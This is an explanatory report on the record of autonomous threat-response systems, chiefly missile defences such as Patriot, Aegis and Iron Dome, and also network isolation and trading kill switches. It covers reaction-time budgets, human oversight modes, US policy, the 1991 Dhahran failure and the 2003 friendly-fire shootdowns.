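# The track record of autonomous threat-response systems in missile defence, cyber defence and financial markets

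## What are these systems, and why is a machine allowed to respond first?

An autonomous threat-response system is a machine that detects a threat, classifies it and acts against it without needing a person's approval for each action. The oldest are air defences. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some later systems cut infected computers off from their networks. Others, known as kill switches, stop a trading firm's orders when the firm passes a preset limit.

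Most of these machines have an automatic mode. A person switches it on and sets its limits, and the system then acts by itself within them, though somebody may still be able to stop it. Almost every incident therefore involves decisions people made hours or years earlier, as well as a decision the machine made in the moment.

### Five steps

These systems work in five steps: detect, classify, decide, act and stop. The decision is usually just a program running its next instruction when a measurement passes a limit.

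The Phalanx is a warship's close-in weapon system (a radar-guided gun or short-range missile that serves as the last defence against incoming weapons). When a missile flies at the ship, the radar picks up an echo and the computer classifies the object from limited information. SIPRI found that air defences generally identify threats by trajectory and velocity, and one of the Phalanx's tests is whether the object is getting closer or further away. If the object passes the tests, the gun fires. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a technical description of the gun, explains that the radar then checks whether the target is destroyed and that an operator can break off the engagement by hand.

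Suppose an intruder has logged in to an office computer with a stolen password and is trying to reach the company's servers. Monitoring software records the odd logins and scores them as suspicious. When the score passes a threshold that the security team chose last year, the software disconnects the computer. The stop step comes when somebody reconnects it. If the supposed intruder was a technician installing an update, the company has disrupted its own work, and the disruption continues until someone notices.

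With a runaway trading program, the threat comes from inside the firm, where faulty software sends orders that nobody intended. A risk control tracks the number of orders and the money at stake. When they exceed the limit, it blocks new orders and cancels the ones still waiting. Classification is crude here too, since a burst of orders from a broken program can look much like a burst from a profitable one. The stop step means letting the firm trade again.

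Military accounts often leave out the fifth step. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on the US Army's Patriot air defence system for over 35 years, uses a four-step table and puts the power to abort a missile in flight under "act". The fifth step should be separate because the systems differ so much in how much harm a late correction can prevent or undo. A Patriot crew has a few seconds to abort a missile, and nobody can call back a burst of gunfire, but an administrator can reconnect a computer with little lasting damage.

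### The argument from speed

The usual reason for letting a machine respond first is that a person would be too slow. Whether that is true in a given case depends on how much time there is to respond and how long a person would take.

A radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. With normal bending of radar waves by the atmosphere, this happens at a distance in kilometres of about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 27.6 kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers that in 92 seconds, and one at twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second, takes 41 seconds.

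The crew does not have all of that time. Suppose it wants to hit the missile 6 kilometres out, which leaves room for a second try. The Sea Sparrow, long the standard ship-defence missile in NATO, averages 350 metres a second according to the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), so it needs 17 seconds to get there. For the machine's own reaction, from detection to launch, we can use SIPRI's figure of 6 seconds for the British Rapier, a land system that does a similar job. The last row of the table adds 10 seconds for an officer to look at the track, check for friendly aircraft and give the order. That figure is a guess, and an officer would probably take longer.

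| | Subsonic, seen at the horizon | Supersonic, seen at the horizon | Subsonic, seen late at 12 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds until it hits the ship | 92 | 41 | 40 |
| Seconds until it is 6 km away | 72 | 32 | 20 |
| Left for everything before launch | 55 | 15 | 3 |
| Left after the machine's 6 seconds | 49 | 9 | none |
| Left after a further 10 for a person | 39 | none | none |

The argument for letting a machine respond first is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest in the first case, where an alert officer can approve the shot with 39 seconds to spare. It is very strong in the second. In the third, even the machine is too slow for an intercept at 6 kilometres, so the ship has to rely on a shorter-range weapon, such as the gun. An interceptor three times as fast as the Sea Sparrow would save about 11 seconds.

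Real attacks tend to fall towards the right-hand side of the table. Ousborne (1993), in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, pointed out that clutter near a coast shortens the range at which radar finds a missile, and that manufacturers were already advertising missiles that could arrive almost together. A ship can guide only so many interceptors at once, so each extra missile leaves less time for the others. Ousborne recommended that operators manage the system through doctrine fixed beforehand "rather than attempt to react to the threat in real time". Under this arrangement, people still make the decisions before they know what is coming.

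Computer intrusions vary much more in speed. David Moore and colleagues showed that when the Slammer worm spread across the internet in January 2003, the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too quickly for a committee to meet and decide on a response. Human intruders are slower. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they broke into to the next, and 51 seconds in the fastest case.

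Trading programs send orders in fractions of a second, but the value of a kill switch depends on how long a fault would otherwise last. In 2012 a faulty program at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order. A person could easily have acted within 45 minutes, so the case for an automatic switch here rests on the money lost in each minute of confusion, roughly $10 million.

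### False alarms and misses

A fast response is useful only if it is correct. The machine can respond to something harmless, which is a false alarm, or fail to respond to a real threat, which is a miss. With a given sensor and set of tests, making one of these errors rarer makes the other more common.

Suppose a ship's computer treats anything approaching above a certain speed as a missile. Aircraft in the area fly at 150 to 280 metres a second, and missiles at 240 to 320. A limit of 230 would catch every missile but also make the ship fire at the faster aircraft, while a limit of 290 would spare every aircraft but let the slower missiles through. No limit avoids both errors, because the two groups overlap between 240 and 280. Avoiding both requires more information, such as a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly).

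People set the limit by deciding which error is worse, and that depends on the setting. A ship under attack in open water can accept more false alarms than one beside a busy air route. How many of a ship's alarms are false also depends on the base rate, the share of observed objects that are real threats.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if a person watches and can veto. Patriot can operate either way. Hawley explains that in semi-automatic mode it will not fire unless the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it will fire unless the operator halts it.

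On paper these are opposites, since if the operator does nothing, one system holds fire and the other shoots. With ten seconds on the clock they can come to much the same thing. The operator who must approve sees a symbol marked as a missile, has no time to find out anything else, and approves. The operator who may veto sees the same symbol, has no grounds for a veto, and lets the shot go. Either way the machine's classification has settled the matter. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even against other evidence, makes this worse.)

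Hawley says the US military has long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it. In his experience, developers and users considered the requirement met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reached a similar view from a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a closer look at four that had brought down the wrong aircraft. They argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that speed and complexity leave them unable to deliberate about particular targets.

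A fair reply is that the commander who chooses the mode, the sector and the hours of operation exercises real control, even if nobody weighs each shot. Bode and Watts accept that these earlier choices count but hold that control at the moment of use is decisive. The time budget suggests that both sides can be right about different attacks, because supervision that is meaningful with 39 seconds to spare means very little when there is no spare time.

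### Why US policy makes an exception for defence

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) builds the argument from speed into its rules for autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon with a human on the loop therefore counts as autonomous, under the label "operator-supervised". People often confuse these terms, a problem that Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) criticises.

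Normally two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before troops receive it. Supervised defensive systems can skip this senior review if they target equipment rather than people and provide local defence of a crewed vehicle or vessel, or of a staffed base, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones. Exempt systems still need testing and a legal review, and officials must document why the exemption applies.

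The directive does not state its reasons, but they are fairly easy to guess from its conditions. In a sudden or mass attack, waiting for approval may mean having no defence. The weapon guards a known place, its targets are mostly things rather than people, and an operator can end the engagement. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that early defensive systems such as Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later weapons. The weak point is the word "materiel", because it includes aircraft, which often have people in them.

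The policy also explicitly accepts some errors. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Never firing would prevent false alarms but let every threat through. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it does not govern automatic network defences.

This text may soon be replaced. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. No replacement appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 version is still the one to go by. In a letter to the Pentagon that June, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces) and whether 90 days left enough time for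 analysis.

The exception covers a very common kind of weapon. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems in 2017, and 63 of them had deployed more than one type. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) gives a much lower figure of at least 30 countries, but it counted only defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode for attacks that leave too little warning for people to respond.

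### What the evidence can support

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from official inquiries, regulators' orders and competitions. Inquiries follow accidents, so they can reconstruct a few minutes in great detail but seldom cover the uneventful months before. Regulators' orders also tend to focus on failures, since a regulator has little reason to write one about a kill switch that worked, but trading records give precise times and sums. Competitions test cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. A contest is more orderly than a working network, but it is better than an inquiry or an order for measuring error rates because the organisers can plant the flaws themselves and so know what each program missed.

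For weapons, secrecy makes all this harder. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the directive's review process "with regard to any particular weapon system". Outsiders cannot list which weapons went through it. Bode and Watts want states to open their operating practices to scrutiny, partly for this reason.

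When a failure rate can't be calculated, the missing figure is usually the denominator. Hawley reports that 2 of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 Iraq war, or 18 percent, were friendly fire. The rate per aircraft tracked, rather than per engagement, must have been far lower, but calculating it would require the number of tracks and the hours each battery spent in automatic mode. Near misses are even harder to count. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War but gives no tally. On computer networks, the numerator can be missing too, because unnoticed intrusions aren't counted as misses.

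In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository would improve the lists of accidents, but analysts couldn't calculate failure rates unless the military also recorded how long each system was switched on and how many objects it tracked.

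## How do automatic missile-defence modes work, and how well have they done?

Patriot's radar sends out pulses, and each echo gives the computer an object's position at one moment. The computer combines these positions into a track that shows the object's altitude, speed and direction. A ballistic missile coasts along an arc once its engine burns out, so the computer can predict where it will be next. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, the computer opens a "range gate" around the predicted position and discards every echo outside it. An echo inside the gate confirms that the object is a missile.

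The computer classifies objects by location, speed, radio emissions and any reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. An object falling at five times the speed of sound cannot be an airliner. An aircraft descending towards a battery is harder to tell from a missile built to home in on radars, and that confusion led to one of the shootdowns of allied aircraft in 2003.

The computer then compares the track with rules that people loaded beforehand, such as which places to defend, and ranks the threats. Patriot also offers a choice of interceptors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the older ones explode near their target, while the newer PAC-3 is a smaller missile that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them. A launcher can be ready to fire in under nine seconds. After launch, the interceptor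 sends data back to the radar to help steer it, and the crew can still abort.

Missile defences have little time to respond to a Scud, the ballistic missile Iraq used in 1991. GAO gives its speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1.7 kilometres a second. A Scud detected by radar at 100 kilometres is about a minute away, and it travels up to 15 kilometres while the launcher gets ready.

### The settings on Aegis and Patriot

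Aegis is the US Navy's equivalent, a combination of radar, computers and missiles on cruisers and destroyers. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the Navy developed it because it needed to stop many anti-ship missiles arriving almost at once, and its live-fire tests in the 1960s had gone badly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared Aegis's settings with Patriot's.

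| What the machine does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Manual identification | Manual identification | Label each track friend, unknown or hostile |
| Labels the tracks too | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification | Check the labels |
| Picks out the threats | Auto SM | Semiautomatic engagement | Fire or hold fire |
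| Fires | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Halt the engagement |

In the Navy's Auto SM mode (for Standard Missile, the ship's main interceptor), a person still has to fire, despite the name. Only Auto-Special launches by itself, against threats that meet parameters set in advance. A "doctrine" is a preset rule that the crew switches on, sometimes for only one area of the sky. The drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter from the screen, so if it removed a real missile, the operator would not see it.

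Patriot has separate settings for identification and firing, so a crew can keep manual control of firing while the computer identifies each detected object.

The Army and Navy have used this similar equipment very differently. Kahn and colleagues found that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy had several sailors work on identifying a track even when Aegis could do it alone. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that the Army no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode because of past friendly fire, although the system still has it. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages* (2026), David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, said that a decision-maker now directs a lower unit to engage a specific target. Recent American successes with Patriot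 are therefore evidence about fast machine advice with a human in the loop, and provide little evidence of how the automatic mode would have performed.

### Iron Dome: predicting where a rocket will land

Israel's Iron Dome defends against short-range rockets, most of which are so inaccurate that they land in fields. Its radar tracks a rocket, its computer predicts where it will land, and the battery fires only if that spot is in a defended area.

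A simplified case shows how precisely a system must measure a rocket's speed to predict where it will land. Without air resistance, a rocket launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A rocket with a range of 20 kilometres leaves at about 443 metres a second and flies for 64 seconds. Because the distance depends on the square of the speed, a 1 percent error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact by about 2 percent, or 400 metres. That can place the predicted impact in an orchard when the rocket will actually hit a street. Tracking the rocket for longer reduces the error but leaves less time to intercept it.

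Iron Dome most often holds fire, so its success rate depends heavily on which rockets are counted. By 4 August in the 2014 Gaza war, the Israeli military had counted 3,356 rockets fired. Of these, 475 misfired or fell inside Gaza, 2,187 landed in open areas, 116 hit populated areas and Iron Dome intercepted 578. That is 17 percent of all rockets, or 83 percent of those that were either intercepted or hit a populated area. By another Israeli count, Iron Dome intercepted 735 of the 799 rockets and mortar shells it engaged during the operation, or 92 percent.

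Critics doubt that many of the reported interceptions destroyed the rocket's warhead. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and the engineer Richard Lloyd separately studied images of the interceptors' paths and judged that most approached at angles from which they were unlikely to destroy the warhead. Lloyd estimated the success rate at 30 to 40 percent, and Postol at below 5 percent. Israeli police also counted 109 rocket hits on urban areas in the 2012 fighting, while the military reported 58. Defenders of the system replied that amateur video is worse than the military's own recordings, and that deaths and damage per rocket had fallen.

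Fewer deaths could reflect better sirens and shelters, which don't protect buildings, so property damage claims are a better test of Iron Dome. There were about 2.4 claims for each rocket that reached Israel in the 2008–09 war, before Iron Dome existed, 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. Estimates that also allow for changes in warhead size put Iron Dome's success rate at under 32 percent of dangerous rockets in 2012 and between 59 and 75 percent in 2014. The critics were therefore probably closer to the truth about 2012, but a rate below 5 percent is very hard to reconcile with the damage in 2014.

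The published totals do not show whether an operator approved each launch, so the results cannot be credited to an automatic mode. The totals also leave out false alarms, such as the 2018 incident in which Iron Dome fired interceptors at machine-gun bullets.

### Tanks, where nobody has time to approve

Trophy, an Israeli system first fitted to Merkava tanks, has to be automatic because people can't respond fast enough. A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 250 metres a second from 100 metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds. Radar panels around the turret detect the projectile, and a computer calculates whether it will hit the vehicle. If it will, a launcher fires a tight burst of metal pellets at it. Otherwise, the system doesn't fire.

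The human decision is whether to switch Trophy on, and it matters most when friendly infantry are walking beside the tank. Trophy made its first combat interception near Gaza in March 2011. Public accounts since then mostly list successes without the number of shots fired at protected tanks, so its success rate can't be calculated reliably.

### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the air base there did not fire because a rounding error in its computer had grown so large that the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place.

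The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a missile's position, the software had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 runs on for ever, as a third does in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million ticks:

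3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances assume a missile moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much. The Patriot project office said the system would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which takes about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

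The slow clock affected the prediction because programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others, as the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992. The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings. An error common to both would have cancelled out, but the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

People had several chances to prevent the failure. Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at one site. On 11 February the project office received Israeli data that revealed a 20 percent shift after eight hours, and it released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st it warned users about "very long run times" without defining the term, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. GAO says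 the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it arrived in Saudi Arabia on the 24th. Both dates could be right if the software took two days to reach the base.

The choice between automatic and semiautomatic mode made no difference. With no confirmed track, the operator had nothing to approve and nothing to veto.

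### The argument over Patriot in 1991

The Army at first claimed that Patriot had intercepted over 95 percent of Scuds in Saudi Arabia and nearly 50 percent in Israel, according to Military Machine's *Patriot Missile System Combat Record*. Postol and his colleague George Lewis studied video of the engagements and concluded that the real rate might have been close to zero. The Army later lowered its figures, but they remained far above zero.

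Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a success. The Iraqi Scuds often broke up as they fell. An interceptor could explode beside a piece of fuel tank, or even hit the missile's body, while the warhead continued to the ground. Knocking a missile off course may be good enough for a battery guarding an airfield, but over a city the warhead will probably hit other people instead.

The video evidence was also disputed. Supporters of Patriot objected that ordinary television cameras take about 30 pictures a second and a Scud moves some 56 metres between pictures, so video could easily miss a successful burst. Postol and Lewis answered that many of the misses they saw were far larger than 56 metres, and that the footage also showed warheads exploding on the ground.

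Better records might have settled the question of Patriot's success rate. GAO found that Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and that US commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared this would shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the recordings revealed the clock problem. In a second report later in 1992, GAO concluded that the data needed to determine how well Patriot had performed did not exist. It found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. That figure is the share of engagements in which success could be demonstrated, although it is often quoted as Patriot's success rate. The initial 95 percent figure is not credible, and a very low rate is quite plausible but unproven.

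The dispute over Patriot's performance continues. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service repeated the Army's account of a successful first interception in January 1991. Inkstick's *Behind the Persistent Myth of the US Army's Patriot Missiles* (2026), a commentary published on 5 December, refers to "years of persistent failures".

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's record from the 2003 invasion of Iraq is better, and is also the clearest case of heavily automatic operation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the board judged the ninth probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic", though it did not give the mode for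 each engagement.

Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, disputed the claim of a perfect record. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), she used the Army's own list of 23 Iraqi launches. Patriot intercepted nine of the missiles, one blew up by itself and four were out of range. That left nine that Patriot should have stopped and did not, so by her count it intercepted 9 of the 18 it should have, or 50 percent.

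Both figures can be right, because Samson counted missiles that Patriot could reach, while the board counted missiles heading for something Patriot was assigned to protect. Shank explains that US air defenders are "not defending dirt", so they don't need to intercept a missile falling on empty desert. The board's denominator is fairer for judging Patriot, but Samson's is useful to people who live outside the defended areas.

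Nine successes is also a small sample, since a system with a true success rate of only 75 percent would still succeed nine times in a row about 8 percent of the time. The missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight, which made them easier targets than the Scuds of 1991, although the board thought their short range and the demand for high-altitude interceptions put some strain on the crews. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the system had to detect a handful of missiles among a very large number of friendly flights.

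### The Red Sea

From October 2023, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired drones and missiles at merchant ships in the Red Sea and the warships protecting them. By the end of January 2024, US destroyers and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles, according to military releases collected in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. The destroyer USS Carney shot down at least 38 of them. These numbers do not give a success rate, because many other weapons got past or flew elsewhere, and some hit merchant ships.

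On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely, the closest call known from that period. The ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, and nobody was hurt. Officials told CNN that US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. If the missile flew at 300 metres a second, it was about five seconds from the ship, compared with 43 seconds at eight miles.

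A defence official declined to tell The War Zone how the Gravely had made the shot, so it is not publicly known whether the gun was in automatic mode. Five seconds is very little time for a person to act, but the missile must have been in range for some time before that, and an operator could have authorised the gun earlier. The last-ditch gun succeeded after the outer defences, which should have stopped the missile first, had failed. The reason for that failure is not public either, and is at least as important as the gun's mode.

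Aegis ships had at least one false alarm in the same campaign. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 by mistake. Both crew members ejected and survived.

### Iran's attacks, 2024 to 2026

Iran's attacks have been by far the largest test of missile defence. Iran attacked Israel in April and October 2024 and during a 12-day war in June 2025. It also struck Israel and the Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026.

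Missiles that fail on their own can distort interception rates, as Iran's 2024 attacks show. US officials said about half of Iran's ballistic missiles failed in April. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* argues that people then wrongly applied this failure rate to October, when Iran launched about 200 missiles and only about 10 percent failed. Suppose 30 of 200 missiles get through. If 20 failed on their own, the defence stopped 150 of the remaining 180, or 83 percent. If 100 failed, it stopped 70 of the remaining 100, or 70 percent. Counting every missile that did not get through as an interception gives 85 percent in both cases.

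Israel's defence ministry claimed to have intercepted 86 percent of the ballistic missiles Iran fired in June 2025. Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted* notes that this was the first precise figure the ministry had released. Calcalist's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict* puts the number fired at about 550, which would leave roughly 77 that Israel and its American helpers did not intercept. Twenty-eight civilians died, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) points out that Israeli aircraft also reduced the number of missiles arriving by hitting launchers and blocking tunnel entrances in Iran.

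The 2026 figures for Israel are similar. Breaking Defense (2026), citing the Times of Israel, reports that Israel's layered defences intercepted almost 90 percent of 650 medium-range ballistic missiles. Arrow-3 interceptors engage missiles first, outside the atmosphere, and other interceptors engage any that get through. But this average over the whole war may overstate how well the defences worked in its last weeks. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* describes growing signs that more missiles were hitting Israel in the later stages, which an analyst it interviewed attributed partly to changes in how Iran launched them.

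The United Arab Emirates published unusually detailed counts. In the first week it detected 205 ballistic missiles and destroyed 190, or 93 percent, while 13 fell in the sea and two on land (The National, 2026). It also intercepted 1,110 of 1,184 drones, or 94 percent. Although the two rates were similar, 74 drones came down inside the country, compared with two missiles.

The interception rate depends on how the missiles that fell in the sea are counted. By 10 March the ministry had counted 262 missiles, of which two landed on the ground and 19 fell in the sea. If all 19 were misses, the defence stopped 241 of 262, or 92 percent. If all 19 were heading for open water and the crews rightly ignored them, it stopped 241 of 243, or 99 percent. Janes, a defence publisher, put the implied rate at 95 percent. It also noted that the ministry's first-day figures amounted to a claim of 100 percent,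 provided that nobody had fired at the five missiles that fell in the sea that day.

These rates come from the defending governments, which want to look well protected to both their own citizens and Iran. Still, the UAE reported only two missile impacts on land, and many more would have been hard to hide in a country where so many people have phones, so its defences very probably did work well. The totals don't include the mode each battery was in, so they don't show whether the defences worked automatically, and US Patriot crews, at least, were approving their shots.

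Intercepting a high share of threats also uses up interceptors. Shank put the price of a PAC-3 at $3 million to $5 million, while some of its targets cost perhaps $200,000. Breaking Defense judged that the defence of Israel had depleted the available US interceptors by a larger share than it had Iran's medium-range missiles. After more fighting in July, Arab News' *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026) reported a think tank's warning that shortages might force the United States and its allies to take more risks to save interceptors. By then, Iran was mixing attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles, according to Turse's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (2026). Under those conditions, a battery set to fire at everything that meets its rules could do well for several days and then run out of interceptors.

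## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries stopped nine Iraqi ballistic missiles but also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot radar locked on to a third allied aircraft, whose pilot fired at the battery. Iraqi jets never challenged the invasion, and many allied pilots thought Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi anti-aircraft missile, according to a history by Benjamin Lambeth that the blog Trench Art draws on.

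### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March (22 March in Greenwich time, the date in the official reports), a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was at about 18,000 feet and had just begun to descend.

A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired a missile, which killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly.

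### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot mistook the signal for that of an enemy missile site and fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. Fox News reported no American casualties. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with the battery, told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that everyone there thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

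According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the soldiers had left the battery on automatic so that they could take cover, and the radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the lock as preparation for firing. But a radar can lock on without a launch following, so it is unknown how close the F-16 came to being hit. Patriot radars locked onto allied aircraft often enough that pilots had a routine of dropping chaff, turning hard and calling the airborne controllers to get the lock broken.

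### The F/A-18

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. On 2 April he and another F/A-18 pilot were flying near Karbala on their way back to their aircraft carrier.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the findings of US Central Command's inquiry. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, where staff also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the second battery launched two interceptors. White saw them, radioed his wingman and turned, but the interceptors turned with him and destroyed his aircraft within about ten seconds.

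The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If two radars each make a certain mistake one time in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will make it at the same time once in a million. But if something outside both radars causes the mistake, they could make it together nearly one time in a thousand, and the second report then adds almost no evidence that the first is correct.

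The false missile track probably had an outside cause. In his 2017 account, Hawley attributed it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In that account, the interceptors flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on their seekers as they got close, and found White's F/A-18, which nobody had mistaken for a missile. But Hawley (2007) had written in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself, and Central Command also concluded this.

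The 2017 version requires a coincidence, since the phantom had to lead the interceptors to within sight of a real aircraft. But unlike Central Command's summary, it explains how a computer could seem to mistake a jet for a much faster ballistic missile. It also fits an Army report, cited by CBS, that batteries in various parts of the theatre were detecting "spurious" ballistic missiles. The computers usually corrected these errors themselves.

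### Did a person or the machine fire?

The Ministry of Defence and Central Command agree that the Patriot crew fired the missile that shot down the Tornado. Central Command concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) says a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. A later account from Brookings says the crew acted on the computer's recommendation.

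Most likely a young officer approved the shot because the computer had labelled the aircraft a missile. Other accounts make the battery sound more independent. CBS described an operator with seconds to override the machine or let it fire, and the Defense Science Board called the operating protocol in the war largely automatic. Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders found a way for batteries to "remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing, which implies that automatic mode had been normal. None of these sources states that this battery fired by itself.

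The sources also disagree about how long that officer had. The British inquiry said about a minute, while Hawley said in 2007 that it was less than ten seconds. In ten seconds the crew could have done very little, but in a minute they could have tried to check with the neighbouring battery by radio. They could also have waited, since the British board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The two figures may measure different intervals, for instance one from the first detection and the other from when the label appeared. The British figure is safer to rely on because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

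The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 probably did fire by itself, although the Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command's summary was vaguer. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of a December 2004 NBC story, quotes the summary as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles "were launched". According to the summary, this broke the procedures for obtaining launch status.

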